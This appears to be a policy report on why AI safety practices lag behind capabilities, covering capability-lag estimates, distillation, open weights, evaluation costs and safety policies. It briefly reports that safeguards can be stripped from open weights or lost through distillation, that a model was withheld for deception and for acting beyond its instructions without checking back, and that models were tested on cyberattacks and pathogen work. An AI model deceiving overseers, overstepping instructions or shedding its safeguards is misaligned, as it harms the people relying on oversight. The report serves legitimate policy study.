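# Why AI safety practices spread more slowly than AI capabilities

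## The practices and the organisations expected to adopt them

AI safety practices are the procedures an organisation uses to find out whether an AI model could cause serious harm and to decide what to do about it. The main ones emerged between 2019 and 2024 at a few frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whose models were among the world's most capable. Other developers now reach comparable capabilities within months, but they tend to adopt the practices later, in weaker form or not at all. People who work on AI policy disagree about why this happens and how much it matters.

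The disagreement concerns four practices: staged release, red-teaming, dangerous-capability evaluations and written safety policies. The labs have changed many of the details of these practices since the early cases.

### Four practices and where they came from

Staged release means giving access to a model in steps and widening it as evidence on risk comes in. OpenAI set the pattern in 2019 with GPT-2, a text-writing model that is small by today's standards. It published smaller versions first so that there was time to study the risks and benefits before releasing a larger one, as its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains. Partners at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's text was. The version with 355 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called its weights) scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million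 version 6.72 and the full 1.5-billion version 6.91. *GPT-2 1.5B release* says the small final increase made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full model, which it did nine months after the first version. Larger language models were already out by then, but OpenAI had kept to its schedule to give later developers a worked example. It conceded that motivated actors could replicate a model without any release. The first full trial of staged release thus showed that one lab's caution gains little time once others have an equivalent model.

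Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt by testers to make a model or product behave harmfully, so that its maker can fix the faults. Armies and computer-security teams used the word for mock attacks on their own side long before AI developers did. In an early AI case, terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies further trained copies of GPT-2 on four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism). OpenAI reported that the researchers showed these copies could produce synthetic propaganda for those positions. Red-teamers today spend much of their effort testing safeguards, which are measures that stop or limit harmful use, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and bans on abusive accounts.

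A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with harm such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, or could evade human control. Testers try to get the model's best performance, since a weaker effort would miss what a determined user could get out of it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, describes how Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, checked how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark.

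Such results mean little without a threshold to compare them with. Anthropic (2023) set one for autonomy at a 50% success rate on a list of tasks, chosen to cover the basic abilities a model would need to gather resources and survive in the real world. It counted a model as reaching the threshold even if the model needed extra training or added tools to do so, provided these cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Including such changes matters because people other than a model's developer often modify it later.

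A safety policy, also called a frontier safety framework, is a company's written rules on which risks it tests for, what results require action and who decides. The idea came from METR, then named ARC Evals, which proposed in September 2023 that developers specify what level of capability they could handle safely with their current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue (reposted as *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*). Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. Models at the time were at level 2, showing early signs of dangerous abilities that were too unreliable to be useful. Level 3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or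 that could act autonomously at a low level. Each level required its own security and release measures, and Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release if a model's abilities advanced faster than those measures.

Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had detailed safety policies by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to METR's 2024 edition of *Common Elements*. At the summit, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute, signed voluntary commitments to publish such a policy. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, commits them to setting thresholds for intolerable risk, red-teaming their frontier models inside and outside the company, and "in the extreme" not developing or deploying a model at all. Four more companies joined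 later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has changed substantially since the 2023 version. The July 2026 version is the ninth listed in its changelog and centres on recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports.

### One model on its way to a product

The organisations that might adopt these practices differ in what they can see and change. A frontier lab that has just trained a model holds the weights, the training data and the full test records, including results from versions without safeguards. If it sells access through an API, which lets customers send requests to the model on the lab's own servers, it can also monitor the traffic. If something goes wrong, it can retrain the model, tighten a filter, close an account or withdraw the product. In October 2024, Anthropic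 described its plans for a lab in this position, which were to check who gets access, screen requests and answers with classifiers, run slower monitoring afterwards for subtler threats, and patch newly found ways around the safeguards. These measures all depend on the model staying on machines that the lab runs or supervises.

A smaller developer, which trains its own general-purpose models with fewer resources, has only outside access to the lab's model, through published documents and the model's answers. It may train its own model on those answers, which is called distillation. This transfers some of the lab model's ability, but not the lab's filters or test records. The lab's evaluation results describe a different model, so the smaller developer has to run its own evaluations. It has as much control over its own model as the lab has over the original, until it publishes the weights.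 The model is then open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and modify it, and the developer can't recall the copies or see what people do with them.

A fine-tuner is a person or organisation that trains an existing model further and uses or republishes the result. The Middlebury researchers, for example, fine-tuned GPT-2. Fine-tuners have the weights and can change almost anything about the model's behaviour, including its refusals. The maker may have published a model card, a short account of a model's abilities and limits like the one that came with GPT-2, but fine-tuners rarely receive the internal records of which attacks worked and which tests the maker skipped. Any published results also describe the model as it was before the extra training.

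When customers fine-tune a model through a lab's API, the lab can oversee the process. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to filtering customers' training data for harmful content and automatically testing whether the modified model had become less safe.

The deployer, at the end of the chain, is an organisation that puts a model built by someone else into a product or its own work, such as a hospital with a triage assistant or a software firm with a chatbot. A deployer using an API sees requests and answers. It can write standing instructions, add its own filters, limit who uses the product and switch supplier. It can't inspect the weights, and it knows only what the supplier chooses to disclose about its testing. A deployer that runs an open-weight copy has the weights but none of the host's monitoring, so it has to add any filters itself. In the UK government's press release on the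 Seoul summit (2024), Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said the company had released safety tools alongside its open-weight Llama 3 model for developers who build on it, though those developers could choose whether to use them.

Many organisations have two of these roles at once. For example, a bank that fine-tunes an open-weight model for its call centre is both a fine-tuner and a deployer.

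Adoption therefore has to mean different things at different points in the chain. A deployer can red-team its product and open it to a few customers first, but it can't stage the release of a model that is already public. It also makes little sense to expect a hospital that uses a lab's model over an API to run its own bioweapons evaluation. It is fairer to ask whether the hospital requested evidence from the supplier and tested the assistant in the setting where patients will encounter it.

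### Stated, carried out, decisive

Published policies are an easy measure of adoption because they can be counted, but a document alone can't confirm how a company will behave. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), ARC Evals wrote that adopting such a policy should ideally be "a strong and reliable signal" that a developer would notice when continuing had become too dangerous, and would react. It helps to separate three depths of adoption.

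A practice is *stated* when an organisation has publicly said that it follows the practice or will do so. Such statements are easy to make, and the organisation may not act on them. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to government testing before release. The following April, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access (cited in Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

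A practice is *carried out* when the organisation does it on real models. The best evidence is a record that includes awkward details. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and listed its shortfalls. One round of evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk, though it was assessing its own work. The list is still better evidence than a policy document, because it shows that tests took place and that someone compared them with the rules.

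A practice is *decisive* when its result can delay, restrict or stop a release. Anthropic made this distinction in 2023, when it promised not to deploy a level 3 model if expert red-teamers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse, and contrasted that with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming". In a more recent example, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

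Outsiders can rarely confirm this depth of adoption unless a test goes badly. The Cornell survey's results favoured releasing GPT-2, and OpenAI released it, but nobody can say whether a worse score would have changed the decision. A developer that has never held a model back may have had no reason to, or its decision-makers may ignore test results.

A company can also retreat to a shallower depth of adoption. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to halt development or release after an unacceptable result. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out that the level 3 protections already in place stayed. The company also added regular public risk reports. The pledge had been weaker than it looked, since a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors were not meeting similar standards. Holden Karnofsky, who led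 the rewrite, accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause unilaterally. A later revision made explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Anthropic still carries out its evaluations, and they may still determine whether it proceeds, but it no longer commits to that in advance.

The depths of adoption don't always come in order. A small developer may test carefully and hold back a bad model without ever publishing a policy, so a count of policy documents will miss some good practice and include some empty promises.

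### Four views of the gap

Four competing views seek to explain why organisations further along the chain adopt fewer of the practices, or argue that they should. The capacity view is that smaller organisations lack the specialists, computing power and money needed for serious testing. The incentive view is that they could do more but have little reason to, because they would pay for it now while the benefits would come later and go mostly to other people. The control view is that several of the practices work only while the developer controls the model, so they stop working once the weights are public, even if the developer is willing and well staffed. The proportionality view is that smaller actors should have lighter duties because their models and products usually add less risk.

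These can all be partly true, but they call for different remedies. Money and shared tools would help with a lack of capacity but would do nothing about weights that are already public. The detailed terms of the Seoul commitments lean towards proportionality. They apply only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read strictly, this excludes a model that trails the frontier by a few months, even if a signatory built it.

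## How far capabilities and safety practices trail the frontier

The four views explain a gap between two delays. The capability lag is the time between a frontier lab's model reaching some level of ability and another developer's model reaching it. The adoption lag is the time between a practice's first use at a frontier lab and its use by another organisation. Several groups have measured the capability lag, and their main estimates for 2026 range from four months to about eight. The adoption lag is harder to measure because a practice has no benchmark score, so one can only estimate it from dates, for one practice and one company at a time.

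### Estimates of the capability lag

Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. Smaller developers in China, such as Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), Moonshot and DeepSeek, made many of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, so the comparison is a reasonable proxy for how far other developers trail the frontier labs. It is imperfect because OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish the weights of some models.

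The broadest measure comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is generous to open-weight models because it counts one as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of many resamples of the benchmark data. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

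In the same data, the gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that pace, it takes about seven months to rise 8 points. The lag on this one index is therefore four, six or seven months, depending on what counts as catching up.

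The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, looked only at cyber abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and finding vulnerabilities, ranging in difficulty from what a data analyst might manage to what takes a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on these as the best closed models from four months earlier. The second used cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One range requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months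 for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its cyber tests.

Two other cyber results show similar lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on a cyber version of the index in October 2026. According to a summary by 4o4 AI, another study, which rated hacking tasks by how long they take human professionals, found that the earlier GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind.

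The longest estimate of the capability lag comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the model was still the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed, with its best results in mathematics, software engineering and natural sciences.

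| Measured by | Test | Model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | Best open-weight model each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber range | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Cyber range | DeepSeek V4 Pro | More than 7 months |
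| Epoch AI | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| 4o4 AI (summary of another study) | Hacking tasks rated by human working time | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| CAISI | Benchmarks in several fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The table lists lags of five months, more than seven months and about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Since the model is the same each time, the differences must come from the tests and the models chosen for comparison. Longer tasks seem to widen the gap. On AISI's short tasks, V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the 32-step range, it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not even the best cyber model of its time. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it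 loses track of a long plan. That distinction may not matter much for the threat from unskilled attackers, who need a model that can complete the whole attack.

Public benchmarks probably understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones. This tuning can raise a model's score by several points without making it as useful as the older closed model it appears to match.

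Unreleased models bias the estimates in the same direction. Frontier labs sometimes hold back their most capable systems for safety or commercial reasons. Epoch can only score models with enough public results, and CAISI compares publicly released American and Chinese models. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best model inside a frontier lab is therefore probably larger than any figure in the table.

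On the other hand, AISI's figure may overstate the lag because of limited elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. AISI didn't tune its set-up to the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. The lag would be shorter for a criminal group or state agency that spent weeks building tools around one downloaded model.

All the estimates also give the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model can match, not how long today's best closed model will keep its lead. The two can differ because progress is uneven. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its estimate can't predict when open-weight models will repeat them. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still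 significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

Four months is best read as a lower estimate of the lag, based on general ability on public tests. For long, unsupervised work, a lag of six to eight months seems more plausible. Even eight months leaves another organisation little time to hire specialists, build tests and write rules before it has a comparable model.

### How capabilities spread

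Frontier labs spend far more on training than their followers do, so it may seem odd that the followers stay so close. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain part of this with a simple model. A developer invests *i* dollars in computing power. Hardware price performance, *f_h*, determines how many operations the money buys, and algorithmic efficiency, *f_a*, determines how well a model trained with that many operations performs. Performance is therefore

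*p = f_a(f_h(i))*

Cheaper chips and better algorithms have two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance each year, which also helps the biggest spenders.

Pilz and colleagues cite rates at which the price performance of chips doubles about every two years and the computation needed for a given score in image classification halves every nine months. Together, these would cut the cost of reproducing a result to about a thirteenth in two years. If language models followed the same path, a training run that cost $100 million, the upper figure reported for GPT-4, would cost about $8 million two years later. A well-funded start-up could afford that, though hobbyists and most university groups still could not.

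Pilz and colleagues then follow a "Capability X", which appears once a model passes some level of performance, through three kinds of developer. As efficiency improves, a large investor at the frontier reaches it first, then a company with a moderate budget, and eventually an individual. By then the large investor has moved on to something better. The same sequence applies if X is a dangerous capability, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. A frontier lab will usually encounter it first, though it may miss it without rigorous testing, and defences can be prepared in the time before others reach it.

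DeepSeek's early models fit the access effect well. On its index, Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, roughly the same score as the original GPT-4, released in March 2023. Epoch's estimates imply that V2 took about a twentieth as much computation to train. The figures don't show how much of that reduction came from better algorithms and how much from other help, such as training on text written by stronger models.

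The access effect alone may not close the gap. Pilz and colleagues point out that the largest companies have raised their spending faster than others and now publish less about their methods, both of which should extend their lead. Followers gain on the leader mainly where extra performance stops being useful. Face recognition is already close to that point, but few people would say the same of hacking or biology.

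A company that trains its own equivalent of the leader's model copies no part of that model, so it starts with no refusals, filters or test results and has to make or borrow them. It can read what the frontier labs publish about their tests, but it can reach the same ability without doing so. The simplest reason safety practices trail capabilities is that competition forces a developer to acquire the ability, while the safeguards are a separate project.

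When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train it. People with ordinary equipment can run smaller open-weight models, and Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less. Renting larger open-weight models is also cheap. At advertised prices, a long run on one of AISI's cyber ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For roughly $1,000 each, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

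Published weights include only some of a model's safeguards. Trained refusals are included because they are part of the model, but AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often remove them easily. Monitoring, input and output filters, and account bans remain on the developer's servers. DeepSeek acknowledges this in its safety policy, according to the Chinese news report *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026).

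Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, requires neither the stronger model's weights nor its full training budget. DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, when it released its reasoning model R1 alongside several versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen that it had trained further on R1's outputs. DeepSeek owned R1, but a company can also distil a competitor's model through the competitor's API. In April 2026, Epoch's Anson Ho discussed distillation and talent as ways for Chinese and open-weight developers to compete with the frontier.

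The effect of distillation on safeguards depends on which answers the developer collects. If the stronger model's refusals are in the training data, the new model may learn to refuse similar requests. But a developer that wants a capable model has reason to remove those refusals, since they don't show how to solve the task. The original lab's filters may keep some dangerous answers out of the data, but they can't block the new model's outputs.

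Customers can also use a frontier model through an API or a finished product, and the safeguards still apply because the model stays on the developer's servers. But Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, states or large terrorist groups might steal a capable model's weights, which would leave the developer with no more control than if it had published them.

A developer can improve a capable base model quickly, however it obtained the model. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, about two months after GLM-5.2, and attributed all of the gains to further training of the same base model. After that announcement, a safety test of GLM-5.2 no longer covered Z.ai's latest model.

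### How long a safety policy took to reach DeepSeek

DeepSeek is an example of the adoption lag. Anthropic published the first safety policy in September 2023. DeepSeek published its own on 3 December 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The lag is 39 calendar months, about five times the longest estimate of the capability lag.

That comparison is unfair to DeepSeek, which had no frontier-level model in September 2023 and so had less reason to want a policy for one. A fairer clock starts when DeepSeek first matched the frontier of that month. On Epoch AI's index, the model to match is the original GPT-4, with a score of 125.96. DeepSeek-V2 scored 124.41 in May 2024, slightly lower but well within the margin of error. From then to the policy is 31 months. DeepSeek-V3 was the first of the company's scored models to pass GPT-4 outright,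 with 133.13 in December 2024, and starting there gives 24 months. (DeepSeek-V2.5 came out between the two and has no score, so the true crossing may have been a few months earlier.)

The later start shortens the delay by 8 to 15 months, or up to about two fifths of the original figure. The remaining delay is still much longer than any estimate of the capability lag, so the time DeepSeek needed to catch up technically can't account for the whole delay.

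People could reasonably object to either starting point. Anthropic wrote its policy before its models were dangerous, so that the rules would be ready when they were needed. A follower that waits until it has matched the frontier defeats that purpose, and it has a published example to copy, which Anthropic did not. This argument supports keeping the 39 months. The Seoul commitments support a later starting point, since on a strict reading they exclude models that trail the frontier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was some months behind on every test in the table, so under those terms the delay might not have begun even by 2026.

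The end date is also uncertain. DeepSeek may have followed some of its policy's rules internally before it published a summary. It had also made shallower commitments earlier, and by January 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) was describing DeepSeek and other Chinese firms as converging with Western companies on safety promises. The lag falls to 16 months at most if a public promise counts as adoption. If adoption requires a policy that has changed a release, nobody outside the company can yet give an end date.

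### A practice that spread in four months

Restrictions on access to cyber-capable models spread much faster. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.ai restricted access to GLM-5.3 about four months later, in August. Relative to its capabilities, Z.ai arguably acted early, because it restricted access before it had matched Mythos Preview. Epoch's cyber index puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier, level with models from January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. DeepSeek, by contrast, adopted a safety policy two years or more after it had matched the relevant frontier model.

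Z.ai can't have withheld the weights as a precaution for much more than two months, because Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model by mid-October. The four-month figure also depends on treating restricted access for cyber-capable models as a new practice. Such restriction is a form of staged release, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-2 in 2019, and the lag measured from then would be about seven years.

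These two cases show that practices don't always take years to spread, and that a company's size or nationality doesn't determine how quickly it adopts them. Two cases are too few to establish an average, or to show that one practice generally spreads faster than another. Z.ai, for example, has been both fast and slow. As Zhipu AI, it signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, but it was still missing from METR's list of companies with a published safety policy in December 2025. That was 19 months after its promise and 27 months after Anthropic's first policy.

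Both examples also come from companies that eventually adopted the practice. A developer that has never published a policy or restricted a model has no adoption date, so its lag can't be included in a calculation like this. Averaging only the known adopters would therefore make safety practices appear to spread faster than they do. The capability estimates have a milder version of the same problem, since they count only the gaps that open-weight models have closed.

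## The view that smaller organisations lack the people and money

On the capacity view, smaller organisations test less because they lack the resources to test well. Its supporters disagree about which resource is scarce, and some stress money. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, argues that evaluation now costs so much that the price "changes who can do it". *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a reason to expect this to last. A given level of AI performance gets cheaper each year, but the cost of benchmarking new models has stayed flat or risen because they are larger and reason at greater length.

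Luca Righetti helped run a large laboratory trial of AI assistance in biology. In an article published by METR (2026), he says the main barrier to more such trials is a shortage of skilled people, especially for operations, the work of organising a complicated study and keeping it going.

Prices and staffing figures exist for most parts of a dangerous-capability evaluation, so both claims can be checked. Evaluators first describe the threat and write tasks that stand in for it. They then get the model to perform as well as it can, measure how well people do similar work, and interpret the results. Finally, someone has to decide how to act on the results.

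### Designing the test

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how they would do it and which part of the work AI would make easier. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) chose a narrow one for the trial that Righetti helped run, which they report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They tested whether AI would help people with almost no laboratory experience carry out the main steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security commented on the design and considered whether publishing the results would be risky.

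This step needs rare knowledge, but no computing power or access to a model. A company with a hundred machine-learning engineers may not employ any virologists. Each new threat also calls for different experts. Righetti expects studies of whether AI helps expert teams design new weapons to be much harder than his own, because experts are harder to recruit than novices and success at original research is harder to define.

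The evaluators then need tasks they can score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes these as proxy tasks, because ethics or cost may rule out testing the dangerous activity from end to end. One example is the set of 70 short cyber tasks that AISI used to compare open and closed models. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Writing and checking the hardest tasks requires someone who could solve them.

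The labour of building safety tests is expensive. Righetti gives the cost of LAB-Bench, the biology benchmark that Anthropic used on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as $2.9 million, and estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in virus laboratories. Smaller developers can often reuse a finished test instead of paying to build their own.

Tests become less useful over time, though. METR's suite of software tasks grew from 170 to 228 in early 2026, when METR added 73, removed 15 and updated another 53. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes the expanded suite as nearly saturated. A suite is saturated when the strongest models solve so many of its tasks that their scores no longer distinguish them. METR's trial of how much AI speeds up programmers also became unreliable, because some programmers declined to take part or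 held back the tasks they expected AI to speed up most. An organisation that borrows a good test this year may need someone to build a harder one next year.

### Running a finished test

AISI's figures allow a rough calculation of the running cost. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of the 70 tasks and capped every attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The most a model could use was therefore

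*70 × 5 × 2.5 million = 875 million tokens*

The cyber-range prices in the previous section ($85 for Claude Opus, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro) are each for 100 million tokens. The table uses those prices to work out the cost of the short tasks, the ten range runs that AISI gave each model, and a version of the short tasks with a cap twenty times higher.

| Test | Most tokens | Claude Opus | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
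|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks, 5 attempts each, 2.5 million cap | 875 million | $740 | $400 | $10 |
| 10 range runs, 100 million cap | 1 billion | $850 | $460 | $12 |
| 70 short tasks, 5 attempts each, 50 million cap | 17.5 billion | $14,900 | $8,050 | $210 |

The figures in the first row are probably too low for Claude Opus and GLM-5.2, because tokens don't cost the same in every kind of test. AISI reports that short tasks that both models solved every time cost $15.17 each for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 each for GLM-5.2. If those figures cover all five attempts, the 70 tasks would cost about $1,060 for Opus and $430 for GLM. If they cover only one attempt, the totals would be about $5,300 and $2,100. Harder tasks would presumably cost more. These are small sums for any company that trains its own general-purpose models.

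A cheap evaluation can be misleading, however. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of its short cyber tasks only when allowed 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model finished the 32-step cyber range with a limit below 30 million. AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about two hours to about 14. A developer that kept the lower limit to save money could conclude that its model was far less dangerous than it was.

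Engineers who know how to set up a test can save some of that money. Hugging Face compares two AI agents on a web-navigation benchmark. One cost $1,577 to run and reached 40% accuracy, while the other cost $171 and reached 42%. The agents used different models and supporting software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the engineers' skill, but it shows how much an inexperienced team could overspend.

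Repeating tests to check their reliability multiplies the cost. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a research project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on running nine models through nine benchmarks once. Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times would cost about $320,000, more than most university groups could afford. A developer that needs to test only its own model would pay about a ninth as much, roughly $4,400 for one run or $36,000 for eight. The previous section roughly estimated that reproducing a GPT-4-scale training run after two years would cost $8 million. The repeated tests would add less than 0.5% to that. The cost of running tests therefore better explains weak testing by academics and small fine-tuners than by companies that train large models.

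Developers also have better access to their models than outside testers do. To find out how dangerous a model can be, testers need a version without its usual safeguards. The models in the biology trial ran without safety classifiers, which an outside group can arrange only if the vendor agrees. A smaller developer already has its own model's weights and can remove the safeguards itself.

### Comparing the model with people

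A model's score is easier to interpret next to a human one, so METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks under the same conditions. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), these professionals earn $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for succeeding and for working fast. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and must pass a qualifying task. METR finds most of them through its staff's professional networks, and a new evaluator would have to build its own. METR also records their screens and reviews the recordings for cheating. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it started with about 460 attempts and kept 286 after excluding failures, rule breaches and attempts at tasks outside the sample.

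Paying one person to attempt a 20-hour cyber range at METR's rates would cost between $1,000 with no bonus and $5,000 with the largest bonus. Claude Opus can attempt the same range for $85. The expense may explain why evaluators often estimate human times for long tasks instead of measuring them. METR's suite has 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five.

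Some tests have few suitable participants anywhere in the world. *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI models with 24 researchers at designing machine-learning experiments. The researchers had experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid for 4 to 16 hours of reading before the test began.

Other questions need a full trial, because a model's score can't show how much it would help a person. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups. In one, 77 people had the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet alone. Over eight weeks they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a biosafety level 2 laboratory, which has equipment and rules for handling moderately hazardous organisms. They attended 37 on average, for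 a total of more than 22,000 paid hours.

The trial also needed approval from an ethics board, an independent statistician to allocate participants and safety training for everyone. Two couriers collected the samples so that the people judging them wouldn't know which group they came from. Righetti says the work took four people's full attention for over a year and puts the cost at $1.9 million. That is about 1,200 times the combined cost, at range prices, of putting Claude Opus through AISI's short tasks and ten range runs.

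Frontier labs don't run a trial like this for every release either. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran this one with funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity. Righetti notes that a lab typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and that four new frontier models came out during the trial. He suggests running such trials about twice a year, on several models at once, to check whether the cheaper benchmarks still give sensible results. Since the largest companies run these trials only occasionally and as a joint effort, it would be unreasonable to fault a smaller developer for not running one alone.

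### Interpreting the result and acting on it

The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect from AI in mid-2025, but it can't rule out a moderate one. Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed the three core tasks, against 6.6% of the group without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. Because so few people succeeded in either group, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they later pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures.

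In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that, on computer-based tasks, novices with AI did much better than novices with only the internet and could even outperform experts. The two findings are compatible if AI helps more with knowledge than with manual skill, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A developer who had read only the computer-based study might be much more worried than one who had read only the laboratory trial. Weighing the two studies requires someone who understands both laboratory work and trial statistics.

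Specialists hadn't predicted the outcome. In a forecasting study attached to the trial, experts and people with strong forecasting records expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to succeed. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged notably after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. The trial cost $1.9 million and reduced disagreement among informed people, which no developer could have done by running another benchmark.

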